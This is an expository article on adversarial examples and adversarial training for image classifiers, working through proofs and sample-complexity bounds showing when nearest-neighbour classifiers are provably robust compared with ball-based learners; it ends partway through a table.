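# How much data adversarial training needs, and when nearest-neighbour and ball-based classifiers are provably robust

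## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the geometry of data

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Ordinary training fits this function to labelled examples. Adversarial training instead fits it to altered versions of them, usually the most damaging point that a search can find in a small ball around each example. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues on geometric grounds that this uses data inefficiently, and that a much older and simpler rule, copying the label of the closest training example, can reach the same robustness with far fewer examples. Separate work in statistical theory also addresses how much data robust classification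 needs, but starts from different assumptions.

### Small changes and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1), the digits became almost unreadable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Optimised changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%. More recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*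 (2026) reports the same weakness in most convolutional networks, a common design for images.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to small changes that add up across many inputs. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of its d inputs. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by ε·m·d, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. This increase grows with d even though each input moves by only ε, and an image has thousands of inputs. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, made a network mislabel a photograph.

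Most work measures the size of a change by its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. All inputs within distance ε of a point x form a norm ball around x, and ε is the attack radius. In the plane, an ℓ2 ball is a disc and an ℓ∞ ball is a square. In d dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube whose corners lie at ℓ2 distance ε√d from the centre, so the two measures can differ more as d grows. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. The usual ℓ∞ attack on it may change each number by up to 8/255 of the full range. Changing every number by the maximum gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 attack radius of 0.5 for the same images.

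### Robust accuracy and how adversarial training works

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change the attacker may make. Robust error is the remaining share. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, too many to test every allowed change, so for most networks researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs that are still labelled correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack can only lower. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The second entry on its CIFAR-10 list (ℓ∞, 8/255) has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under the best attack known.

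On that list, an ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The top entry, from 2024, labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Newer results are in the same range, such as the robust accuracy of 72.03% reported in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026). Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that the leaderboard's robust CIFAR-10 networks are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a related design.

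Nearly all the leading entries rest on a formulation from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write θ for the network's weights, η for the attacker's change and L for the loss, a number that is large when the network gives a confident wrong answer. The aim is to choose θ so as to

minimise  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + η, y) ],

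where E is the average over inputs x with their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the worst change to one input. The outer minimum is the trainer's, to find weights for which even the worst change does little harm.

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum by projected gradient descent (the name has stuck, although the search climbs the loss). For an ℓ∞ attack it starts at a random point of the cube around x. It computes how the loss varies with each coordinate of the input, moves every coordinate by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and then clips any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value. In symbols,

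xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ),

where Π is the clipping, or for other norms the projection back onto the ball. After a set number of steps the training procedure takes the point it has reached, keeps the original label, and updates the weights as if that point had been the training example. For the next batch it attacks the updated network.

The loss can have many peaks inside one ball, so the search may not reach the highest. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The searches ended at many different peaks, but these had nearly the same height, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that one gradient search is about as good as another, though they acknowledged that there could still be an isolated higher peak that gradients do not lead to.

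Searching for the worst point matters more than adding variety to the data. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a one-step version of this search on handwritten digits. Their network mislabelled 89.4% of attacked images after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error between 86% and 91%.

The objective averages over all possible data, but a trainer has only n examples, so in practice the method searches n balls, one around each example. The objective does not directly constrain the labels between the balls.

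### The nearest-neighbour rule

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples instead of fitting weights, and gives a new input the label of the closest example or the majority label of the K closest. When K = 1, the classifier divides the input space into Voronoi cells, one for each training point. A point's cell contains all inputs closer to it than to any other training point. Under ℓ2 distance, the cells of two training points in the plane are the half-planes on either side of the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them. With more points, each cell is a convex region whose edges are pieces of such bisectors, and the decision boundary consists of the edges between cells with different labels.

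Both methods therefore spread labels outward from the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, traced the difference between the methods to the regions each uses. The balls all have the same radius, while Voronoi cells fill the space and vary in shape with the positions of neighbouring points.

### Two circles

To compare the two, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that the data of each class lie on a smooth surface of low dimension k inside the d-dimensional input space. This assumption is called the manifold hypothesis, and the surfaces together are called the data manifold. They make it because realistic images fill very little of the space of possible images. Almost any random setting of 3,072 pixel values looks like static.

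In one of their examples, class A is a circle of radius 1 and class B is a circle of radius 3 with the same centre. A circle is a curve, so k = 1, and in the plane d = 2. The codimension, d − k, is therefore 1, and the only direction perpendicular to the circle at each point is the radial one. The same two circles have codimension 2 in three-dimensional space and would have codimension 3,071 in the space of CIFAR-10 images.

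The tube is the set of points an attacker can reach by starting anywhere on the data manifold and moving by up to ε. For data on two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 in the plane, the tube is two flat rings, one between radius 1 − ε and 1 + ε and the other between 3 − ε and 3 + ε. In three dimensions, it is two solid hoops. The tube has the full dimension d of the input space, however low the dimension of the data manifold, and a robust classifier must be correct on all of it.

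A classifier can label every point correctly on the circles, and even on flat rings around them, and still fail just outside the plane. Let r be a point's distance from the line that passes through the common centre at right angles to the plane, and let z be its height above the plane. Suppose the classifier labels a point A if r + 10z < 2 and B otherwise. At z = 0 the boundary is the circle of radius 2, midway between the classes, but raising a point of the inner circle by slightly more than 0.1 flips its label. With 100 extra coordinates instead of one, each with the same weight of 10, a move of length 0.01 is enough. The fault can't be detected from the training points, since they all have z = 0. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that adversarial examples arise because training produces a boundary that fits the low-dimensional data but is wrong nearby, and high codimension provides many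 directions in which it can be wrong.

The boundary should instead follow the decision axis, which is the set of points for which two or more classes are tied for nearest. For the two circles in the plane, the decision axis is the circle of radius 2. In three dimensions, it is the upright cylinder of radius 2. The common centre is not on the decision axis because its nearest data points, which make up the whole inner circle, all have the same label.

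Every path from class A to class B crosses the decision axis. Along the path, the distance to A minus the distance to B changes continuously from negative to positive, so it must be zero at some point, and that point lies on the axis. The axis can therefore serve as a decision boundary.

The reach, ρ, is the smallest distance from the data manifold to the decision axis. For the circles, ρ = 1. When ε is smaller than ρ, the tube does not touch the axis, so a classifier that uses the axis as its boundary classifies every point in the tube correctly. The reach is also half the smallest distance between classes.

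Let D be the smallest distance between points of different classes, let a and b be points of different classes at distance D, and let m be their midpoint, which is D/2 from each. Suppose another data point c were closer to m than D/2. Its class differs from that of at least one of a and b, say a. By the triangle inequality, the distance from a to c would then be less than D/2 + D/2 = D, which contradicts the definition of D. So a and b are both nearest data points to m, m lies on the decision axis, and ρ is at most D/2.

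Let t be the distance from any point of the decision axis to its nearest data points. Two of these, p and q, have different classes, so they are at least D apart. They are also at most 2t apart, because each is at distance t from the axis point. Hence t is at least D/2 for every axis point, and ρ = D/2. The circles are 2 apart at their closest, which gives ρ = 1 again. Some papers state the same condition without surfaces and call data r-separated when points of different classes are at least 2r apart. No classifier can withstand an attack with ε equal to ρ or more, because the attacker can then move both a and b to m.

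The argument works for any norm, but the reach depends on the norm. In ℓ∞ distance the circles are closest along the diagonals, for instance at (0.71, 0.71) and (2.12, 2.12), where both coordinates differ by 1.41. The ℓ∞ reach is therefore 0.71. The axis also moves, and in high dimensions it moves drastically. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved for concentric spheres that the best boundary against ℓ∞ attacks is so close to the inner sphere that an ℓ2 change of order 1/√d is enough to cross the boundary. They used this to explain why the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, fell to 35% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks in another group's tests. That group had called this overfitting, but on the geometric account the network had learned what it was trained to do.

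The last notion concerns the training set. A training set is a δ-cover if every point of the data manifold has a training point of the same class within distance δ. Put eight evenly spaced points on each circle, at the same eight angles. The points of the outer circle farthest from any example sit midway between two neighbours, at a distance of 1.17 from each. The sixteen points are thus a δ-cover for δ = 1.17 and for nothing smaller. (As long as δ is below 2ρ, the words "of the same class" add no burden, since a training point of another class is at least 2ρ away.)

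### Two meanings of sample complexity

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given probability. Robustness researchers also use the term for a question that does not involve probability, and results for one do not transfer to the other.

A value of δ specifies how dense a training set must be for the classifier to be right on the whole tube, and from δ one can work out how many points a cover needs. Every part of the data manifold counts equally, including parts where data almost never fall, because the attacker may start anywhere.

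In the statistical version of the question, training examples and test inputs are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and the attacker then alters the test inputs. In the setup of Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, each input x has a set U(x) of allowed versions, such as a norm ball. A classifier makes a robust error on x if it mislabels any member of U(x). The learner must, with high probability, come within a target error a of the best classifier in some fixed class, such as all networks of one architecture. Robust empirical risk minimisation, a formal idealisation of adversarial training, chooses the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that a learner that combines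 many such classifiers can succeed with a number of examples that grows only linearly with the VC dimension v, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

To see the difference, suppose that one input in a thousand falls on a particular arc of the outer circle. A random training set of 1,000 examples misses the arc with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A classifier that is wrong on the whole arc and right elsewhere has a robust error of 0.1%, well within a target of 1%. But it fails in the geometric sense, and an attacker who can choose the starting point can always fool it.

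The geometric question assumes that the classes are separated but does not restrict the form of the classifier. The statistical question allows the classes to overlap and U(x) to be any set, but its guarantee is only relative to the best classifier in the chosen hypothesis class. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, also separates the number of samples from their density within a class, and reports that increasing either tends to improve robustness.

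### The claim of 2018

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call adversarial training sample-inefficient in the geometric sense, and their claim is about an idealised version of it. Their ball-based learner is any learner guaranteed to be correct within distance ρ of each training point. Outside these balls, it may output anything. The radius is generous because ρ is the largest attack radius that any classifier could withstand.

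The sixteen points on the two circles are enough to show a difference between the ball-based learner and the nearest-neighbour rule. Neighbouring points on the outer circle are 2.30 apart, so balls of radius 1 leave gaps between them, and the ball-based learner may mislabel points on that circle. The nearest-neighbour boundary for the same points is a regular octagon drawn around the circle of radius 2. Its corners lie at radius 2.16, so the nearest-neighbour classifier labels both circles correctly and withstands ℓ2 attacks of size up to 0.83. Rotating the inner eight points by half the angle between neighbours lowers that figure to 0.74, but the classifier still makes no mistakes on the data.

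According to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, for some data manifolds the nearest-neighbour classifier needs exponentially fewer training points than the ball-based learner to be correct on the whole tube around the manifold. The exponent grows with the dimension k of the data. They derive this result from one density condition for each method.

The inefficiency result holds only if correctness inside the balls is the only guarantee. A real network's architecture and training favour some boundaries over others, so it may well label the gaps between training points correctly. It may also fail inside the balls, where the ball-based learner is correct by definition. The theorem therefore limits only what one can prove from correctness in the balls, and how closely trained networks follow it has to be tested by experiment.

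## How dense the training set must be

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give one density condition for each method. Both conditions assume that the training set is a δ-cover of the data manifold and that the attack radius ε is smaller than the reach ρ.

- The nearest-neighbour classifier with K = 1 labels the whole tube correctly if δ ≤ 2(ρ − ε).
- The ball-based learner labels the whole tube correctly if δ ≤ ρ − ε.

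Against the same attack, the nearest-neighbour classifier can therefore work with a cover twice as coarse.

### Proof of the two conditions

Let q be any point in the tube around class A. Then A has a data point y within distance ε of q, and an attacker who starts at y can reach q. Because the training set is a δ-cover, some training point x of class A lies within δ of y. By the triangle inequality,

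‖q − x‖ ≤ ‖q − y‖ + ‖y − x‖ ≤ ε + δ.

Now let z be any data point of another class. Points of different classes are at least 2ρ apart, so

‖q − z‖ ≥ ‖y − z‖ − ‖q − y‖ ≥ 2ρ − ε.

Every training point outside class A is such a z, so this holds for all of them. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels q correctly if x is closer to q than any of these points, which is guaranteed when ε + δ < 2ρ − ε, that is, when δ < 2(ρ − ε). The ball-based learner labels q correctly if q lies within ρ of a training point of class A, which is guaranteed when ε + δ ≤ ρ, that is, when δ ≤ ρ − ε.

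The factor of two comes from the different distances that the two methods allow between q and x. The ball rule requires q to be within a fixed radius ρ of x, while the nearest-neighbour rule only requires x to be closer to q than the other classes are, and they are at least 2ρ − ε away. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.2, for example, q may be up to 1.8 from x under the nearest-neighbour rule, but only up to 1 under the ball rule. The attacker has used 0.2 of that distance, which leaves 1.6 for the cover under the nearest-neighbour rule and 0.8 under the ball rule.

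The proof does not use the smoothness of the data manifold, its dimension k or the input dimension d. Dimension affects only the number of training points in a δ-cover, and the factor of two in δ can change that number by a factor exponential in k.

The argument extends to odd K above 1 if every data point has at least (K + 1)/2 training points of its own class within δ. These points are all closer to q than any training point of another class, so they form a majority of the K nearest.

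*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) applies the same argument to single inputs. It studies classifiers that store labelled reference points, called prototypes, and give each input the label of the closest one. An input is guaranteed to withstand any attack smaller than half the difference between its distance to the closest prototype of another class and its distance to the closest prototype of its own class. For a point on the data manifold, the first distance is at least 2ρ and the second is at most δ, so half the difference is at least ρ − δ/2, which is the nearest-neighbour condition solved for ε. The single-input version is easier to apply because it needs only the stored points and the input's true label, while ρ and δ depend on a manifold that nobody knows for real images.

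*On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) covers the two extreme cases. At a training point, the distance to the nearest training point of the same class is zero, so the classifier withstands attacks up to ρ, half the distance between the classes. For test points, the paper proves this only in the limit of infinitely many training examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) covers an intermediate case for ℓ∞ distance. If the classes are 2ρ apart and a test point has a training point of its own class within ρ, the nearest-neighbour classifier withstands changes smaller than ρ/2.

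### What a given density guarantees

The conditions guarantee that the nearest-neighbour classifier is correct for attack radii up to ε = ρ − δ/2, and the ball-based learner for radii up to ε = ρ − δ. The table gives these limits for ρ = 1.

| Cover radius δ | Nearest neighbour, ε up to | Ball-based learner, ε up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | no guarantee |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
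| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

With a 1-cover, the balls only just reach every data point, so the ball-based classifier has no guaranteed robustness, while the nearest-neighbour classifier withstands attacks up to half the reach. Guaranteeing robustness up to 0.75 of the reach takes a 0.5-cover for the nearest-neighbour classifier and a 0.25-cover for the balls. With a δ-cover, the two guaranteed radii differ by δ/2, so the gap shrinks as the training set becomes denser. For any given radius, though, the nearest-neighbour classifier can use a δ twice as large as the balls need.

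Both classifiers can withstand much larger attacks than guaranteed. In the earlier example of circles of radius 1 and 3, the training points can be evenly spaced and placed at the same angles on both circles. With eight points per circle, the nearest-neighbour classifier is guaranteed to withstand attacks only up to 0.41, but it actually withstands attacks up to 0.83. With sixteen points per circle, δ = 0.59. The guarantees are then 0.71 for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 0.41 for the balls, while the real limits are 0.96 and 0.75.

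The guarantees are low because the proof adds ε to δ, as if the attacker moved directly away from the nearest training point. On a circle, the nearest training point lies along the curve, but the attacker moves off the curve, roughly at right angles to it. If a point is 0.59 from its nearest training point, an attack of size 0.7 ends about 0.92 from that training point, rather than the 1.29 given by adding the two distances.

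For some data the conditions are exact. Let class A be a segment of the number line that ends at 0, and let class B be a segment that starts at 2, so that ρ = 1. B has a training point at 2, and the last training point of A is at −δ. An attacker who starts at 0 and moves right by ε ends at distance ε + δ from A's training point and 2 − ε from B's, so the nearest-neighbour classifier is right only if δ < 2(1 − ε). The ball around −δ ends at 1 − δ, so the ball-based learner has no guarantee beyond that point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note that their conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, but this example shows that neither condition can be loosened without assuming more about the shape of the data.

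### Training points that lie off the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove a version for noisy training points, which may lie up to τ away from the manifold of their class, with τ < ρ. Here δ is the largest distance from a data point to the closest noisy training point of its class. The nearest-neighbour condition becomes

δ ≤ 2(ρ − ε) − τ.

The bound on the distance from q to its own class does not change. A training point of another class may now be up to τ closer, so its distance from q is at least 2ρ − ε − τ, and the condition follows as before. The guaranteed attack radius is ρ − (δ + τ)/2. With ρ = 1, δ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, this radius is 0.7, compared with 0.75 without noise.

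Noise usually makes the cover coarser too. If every point of a clean 0.5-cover moves by up to 0.1, δ can rise to 0.6, which lowers the guarantee to 0.65.

The stated result covers only the nearest-neighbour classifier. The ball-based learner needs a new definition, because two noisy training points of different classes can be as close as 2ρ − 2τ. Balls of radius ρ around them would overlap, and no classifier could give the overlap both labels. With balls of radius ρ − τ, the same steps give δ ≤ ρ − ε − τ. In the example where δ rises to 0.6, this guarantees correctness up to an attack radius of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the clean cover. The noise reduces the guaranteed radius twice as much for the balls as for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Both calculations assume that every label is correct.

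### The boundary approaches the decision axis

As the training set becomes denser, the nearest-neighbour boundary approaches the decision axis. Let w be a point on the boundary between classes A and B, and let s be its distance to the closest training points, one from each class. Class A is at most s from w because it contains one of these training points. It is also at least s − δ away. If A had a data point closer than s − δ, the cover would include a training point of A within δ of it, and that training point would be less than s from w. The same holds for B. The distances from w to the two classes therefore differ by at most δ, and no third class is closer than s − δ.

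The two distances are equal on the decision axis. As δ goes to zero, the part of the boundary inside any bounded region must therefore approach the axis. For the two circles, the axis has radius 2, and the corners of the boundary lie at radius 2.16 with eight training points per circle, 2.04 with sixteen and 2.01 with thirty-two.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also give a formula for how far the boundary can be from the axis. As printed, it requires w to be closer than ρ to both classes, which is impossible because the two distances add up to at least 2ρ. The limit does not depend on this formula.

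As the training set becomes denser, the classifier approaches a rule that gives each input the label of the nearest class. For r-separated data, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) builds this rule from a score whose sign gives the label. Near the data, the score changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance. A smooth and fully robust classifier therefore exists for any separated classes, and the density conditions concern how many examples a learner needs to get close to it.

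### Assumptions in the fine print

The conditions include the case of equality, where ties can occur. In the example of the two segments with δ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the attacked point is 1.5 from a training point of each class, so the nearest-neighbour rule does not determine its label. It is safer to read the condition as δ < 2(ρ − ε), and the radii in the table as limits that an attack must stay below. The ball-based learner has a similar problem when two training points of different classes are exactly 2ρ apart. Their balls touch at the midpoint, and the definition assigns it both labels. Leaving out the surface of each ball removes the contradiction, but the learner's condition then becomes strict as well.

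Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state the theorem for every ℓp distance with p > 0, where the ℓp distance is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute coordinate differences. Their proof relies on the triangle inequality, which holds only for p ≥ 1. For p = 1/2, the distance from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 4, which is more than the total distance of 2 through (1, 0).

The theorem itself fails for p = 1/2. Let class A lie on the horizontal axis with training points at the odd integers, and let class B lie on the horizontal line at height 2 with training points at the even integers. Then ρ = 1 and δ = 1, so the condition allows ε = 0.4. But the point (0, 0.4) is at distance 2.66 from the closest training points of A and 1.6 from the training point of B at (0, 2), so the nearest-neighbour classifier mislabels it. This does not affect the usual choices of p, which are 1, 2 and ∞.

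If the classes touch, ρ = 0 and no density gives a guarantee against any attack. Separated classes also have no guarantee when ε exceeds ρ, because their tubes overlap. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate the best possible accuracy on a point drawn uniformly from two overlapping tubes as 1 minus half the overlap's share of the total volume. For the two circles in the plane with ε = 1.5, the overlap is the ring between radius 1.5 and 2.5, which is about 20% of the total area, so no classifier can exceed about 90%. Classes whose data themselves overlap need a different theory. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that in this setting an attack increases the error in the worst case, even for a learner that knows the distribution.

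### One norm at a time

The conditions hold only when the attack radius, the cover radius, the reach and the nearest-neighbour rule all use the same norm to measure distance.

Converting from one norm to another can make a robustness guarantee much harder to satisfy. Since an ℓ∞ attack can have an ℓ2 size of ε√d, a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses ℓ2 distance withstands it if δ < 2(ρ − ε√d), with δ and ρ in ℓ2. Against the usual ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, this guarantee needs classes at least 3.5 apart in ℓ2. For an attack in an ℓp norm with p between 1 and 2, the conversion adds no requirement, because the ℓ2 size of a change is never larger than its ℓp size. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* notes this for training points. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* avoids the conversion. For each prototype of another class, it considers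 the region where that prototype is closer, in the classifier's norm, than every prototype of the right class, and measures the distance from the input to this region in the attacker's norm. The smallest of these distances is the exact attack radius that the input withstands.

The best boundary also changes with the norm, and the concentric spheres of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show by how much. Take spheres of radius r₁ and r₂ in d dimensions. Rest an ℓ∞ ball, a cube of half-width Δ, on the top point of the inner sphere, (0, …, 0, r₁), and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube, (0, …, 0, r₁ + Δ), is then at ℓ∞ distance Δ from both spheres, so it lies on the ℓ∞ decision axis. An upper corner has d − 1 coordinates of size Δ and a last coordinate of r₁ + 2Δ, which gives

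(d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂²,

Δ = ( −2r₁ + √( r₁² + 3r₂² + d(r₂² − r₁²) ) ) / (d + 3).

For large d, Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With radii 1 and 3, Δ is 0.93 in the plane, 0.26 in 100 dimensions and 0.05 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. The move from the top point to the centre of the cube changes only one coordinate, so its ℓ2 size is also Δ. In 3,072 dimensions, an ℓ2 attack of about 0.05 can therefore cross the ℓ∞ decision axis. No ℓ2 attack smaller than 1 crosses the ℓ2 decision axis, which is a sphere of radius 2.

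They conclude that, in general, no single boundary is optimally robust in all norms. The spheres do not quite prove this if robustness is measured by the smallest distance from the data to the boundary. The spheres of radius 1 and 3 are 2/√d apart in ℓ∞, so no classifier withstands ℓ∞ attacks of size 1/√d or more. The boundary at radius 2 reaches this limit, because each of its points is at least 1 from the data in ℓ2 and hence at least 1/√d in ℓ∞. It is optimal in both norms, so a learner that optimized only worst-case robustness would not have to give up any ℓ2 robustness on these spheres.

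Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that for some data no classifier can be robust to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Their data have two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label with a fixed probability of at least one half. Each of the d weak features is the label times a small number η, of order 1/√d, plus random noise of standard deviation 1. An ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, can flip the strong feature with a budget of 2. An ℓ∞ attack that changes each feature by up to 2η can reverse the average of the weak features. Every classifier's average error rate under these two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same label.

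Trained networks show a similar conflict. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 against attacks in different norms. The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 46.6% under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 and 58.0% under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. The network trained against ℓ2 attacks scored 28.2% and 70.1% on the same two tests. Under ℓ1 attacks of size 12, the two networks scored 5.3% and 27.3%, respectively. Training on a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks raised robust accuracy under ℓ1 attacks to 47.7% but lowered it under ℓ∞ attacks from 46.6% to 40.0%.

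The ranking of defended networks depends on the attack radius, ε, as well as the norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that 17 defended CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking when ε differed from the value RobustBench uses.

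## How many samples the density conditions cost

The density conditions limit the cover radius δ, and a smaller δ requires a larger training set size n. On the two circles, halving δ took twice as many points. On a surface it takes about four times as many, and on a k-dimensional manifold about 2ᵏ times as many.

### Covering numbers

The covering number N(δ) is the size of the smallest δ-cover. Comparing volumes shows how it grows. Take a flat data manifold of k-dimensional volume V, and let ωₖ be the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius 1. Each training point covers a volume of at most ωₖδᵏ, so

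N(δ) ≥ V / (ωₖδᵏ).

For an upper bound, pick points one at a time, each at least δ from all earlier ones, until no more fit. The result is a δ-cover, because any point farther than δ from all the others would still have fitted. The balls of radius δ/2 around these points do not overlap, and they all lie inside the manifold enlarged by δ/2 on every side. If the enlarged set has volume V⁺, then

N(δ) ≤ 2ᵏ V⁺ / (ωₖδᵏ).

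Both bounds grow as δ^(−k), and neither contains the input dimension d. *Flavors of Translative Coverings* (Naszódi, 2016) surveys these bounds and several sharper ones. Curvature changes the constants but not the exponent. *Points on manifolds with asymptotically optimal covering radius* (Breger, Ehler and Gräf, 2016) shows that n points on a compact smooth manifold have a cover radius of at least order n^(−1/k), and that well-chosen points achieve this order.

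By the lower bound, a 0.5-cover of a 20-dimensional cube of side 1 needs at least 41 million points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use a regular grid with spacing 2δ/√k, which is easy to construct but wasteful in high dimensions. Their formula gives about 10 trillion points for the same cube and radius.

### Random training sets

Real training examples are drawn at random rather than placed at the best positions, so they leave gaps. Filling those gaps takes extra examples, much as in the coupon collector's problem. If each packet contains one of N equally likely pictures, a collector needs about N ln N packets to complete the set, rather than N, because the last few pictures take so long to turn up.

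Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, applied this reasoning to manifolds. They needed a cover to work out how many random points reveal the number of pieces and holes in an unknown manifold. *Computing Fréchet Means on Unknown Submanifolds of Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) gives a short version for any distribution.

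Cover the manifold with N = N(δ/2) balls of radius δ/2. If every ball contains a training point, the training set is a δ-cover, since each data point is within δ/2 of a ball's centre and the centre is within δ/2 of a training point. Let p be the smallest probability that one random example lands in a given ball. All n examples miss that ball with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). The probability that they miss at least one of the N balls is then at most N·e^(−pn). This is no more than a chosen failure probability ζ if

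n ≥ (1/p) · ( ln N + ln(1/ζ) ).

If examples are spread uniformly over the manifold, 1/p and N are both of order δ⁻ᵏ, so n is of order δ⁻ᵏ ln(1/δ).

Niyogi and colleagues express p and N through the manifold's volume and a length R. This is the largest radius to which one can thicken the manifold before perpendicular lines from different points meet. It limits both how sharply the manifold bends and how close its separate parts come to each other. Their bound for a δ-cover, which requires δ < R/4, is

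n ≥ β₁ ( ln β₂ + ln(1/ζ) ),

where β₁ = V / (cosᵏθ₁ · ωₖ(δ/2)ᵏ) with sin θ₁ = δ/(4R), and β₂ = V / (cosᵏθ₂ · ωₖ(δ/4)ᵏ) with sin θ₂ = δ/(8R). The cosines correct for curvature.

For the circles of radius 1 and 3, R = 1 and the total length is 8π. A 0.2-cover takes 64 well-placed points. Under the bound, about 1,275 random points are enough to form a 0.2-cover with 99% probability. A direct calculation from the gaps between neighbouring points gives about 700, so the bound is too high by less than a factor of two, and most of the excess over 64 comes from placing the points at random.

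Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, found the exact rate for uniform examples. On a smooth manifold without edges, the average cover radius satisfies

n / ln n ≈ V / (ωₖδᵏ)

for large n. Random sampling thus needs about ln n times the number in the simple volume bound. Edges make it worse. For a k-dimensional cube, the right-hand side gains a factor of 2^(k−1)/k, which is 1 in the plane but about 26,000 for k = 20. A small ball centred on an edge of the cube has only 1/2^(k−1) of its volume inside the cube, so random examples rarely land in it.

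Many more examples can be needed when the distribution puts little probability on part of the manifold. If the rarest of 100 balls has probability 1/1,000, the general bound requires about 9,200 examples to hit all of them with 99% probability. If some part has probability zero, no number of examples is enough, although an attacker can still start there under the geometric definition of robustness.

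The nearest-neighbour classifier and the ball-based learner both need their samples to form a cover, so drawing samples at random adds a logarithmic factor to the number each needs. This factor is slightly larger for the denser cover, but this barely changes the ratio between the two sample sizes.

### Two parallel plates

The general conditions are only sufficient, so the factor of two between them does not prove that the ball-based learner needs more data. To prove a gap, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use two parallel plates, each a k-dimensional cube of side s. Class A lies at height 0 and class B directly above it at height 2, so ρ = 1.

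Suppose an attacker starts at a point y of class A and moves straight up by ε. If the nearest training point of class A is at distance δ from y, it is now at distance √(ε² + δ²), by Pythagoras. This is shorter than the ε + δ of the general proof. Class B is at least 2 − ε away. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore right if

ε² + δ² < (2 − ε)², that is, δ < 2√(1 − ε).

The ball-based learner is right if the attacked point is within 1 of the training point:

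ε² + δ² ≤ 1, that is, δ ≤ √(1 − ε²).

The first limit on δ is 2/√(1 + ε) times the second. If covering numbers are proportional to δ⁻ᵏ, the ball-based learner needs

( 2/√(1 + ε) )ᵏ

times as many training points. Since ε < 1, this is more than 2^(k/2).

| Dimension k | Ratio at ε = 0.1 | Ratio at ε = 0.5 | Ratio at ε = 0.9 | 2^(k/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2 |
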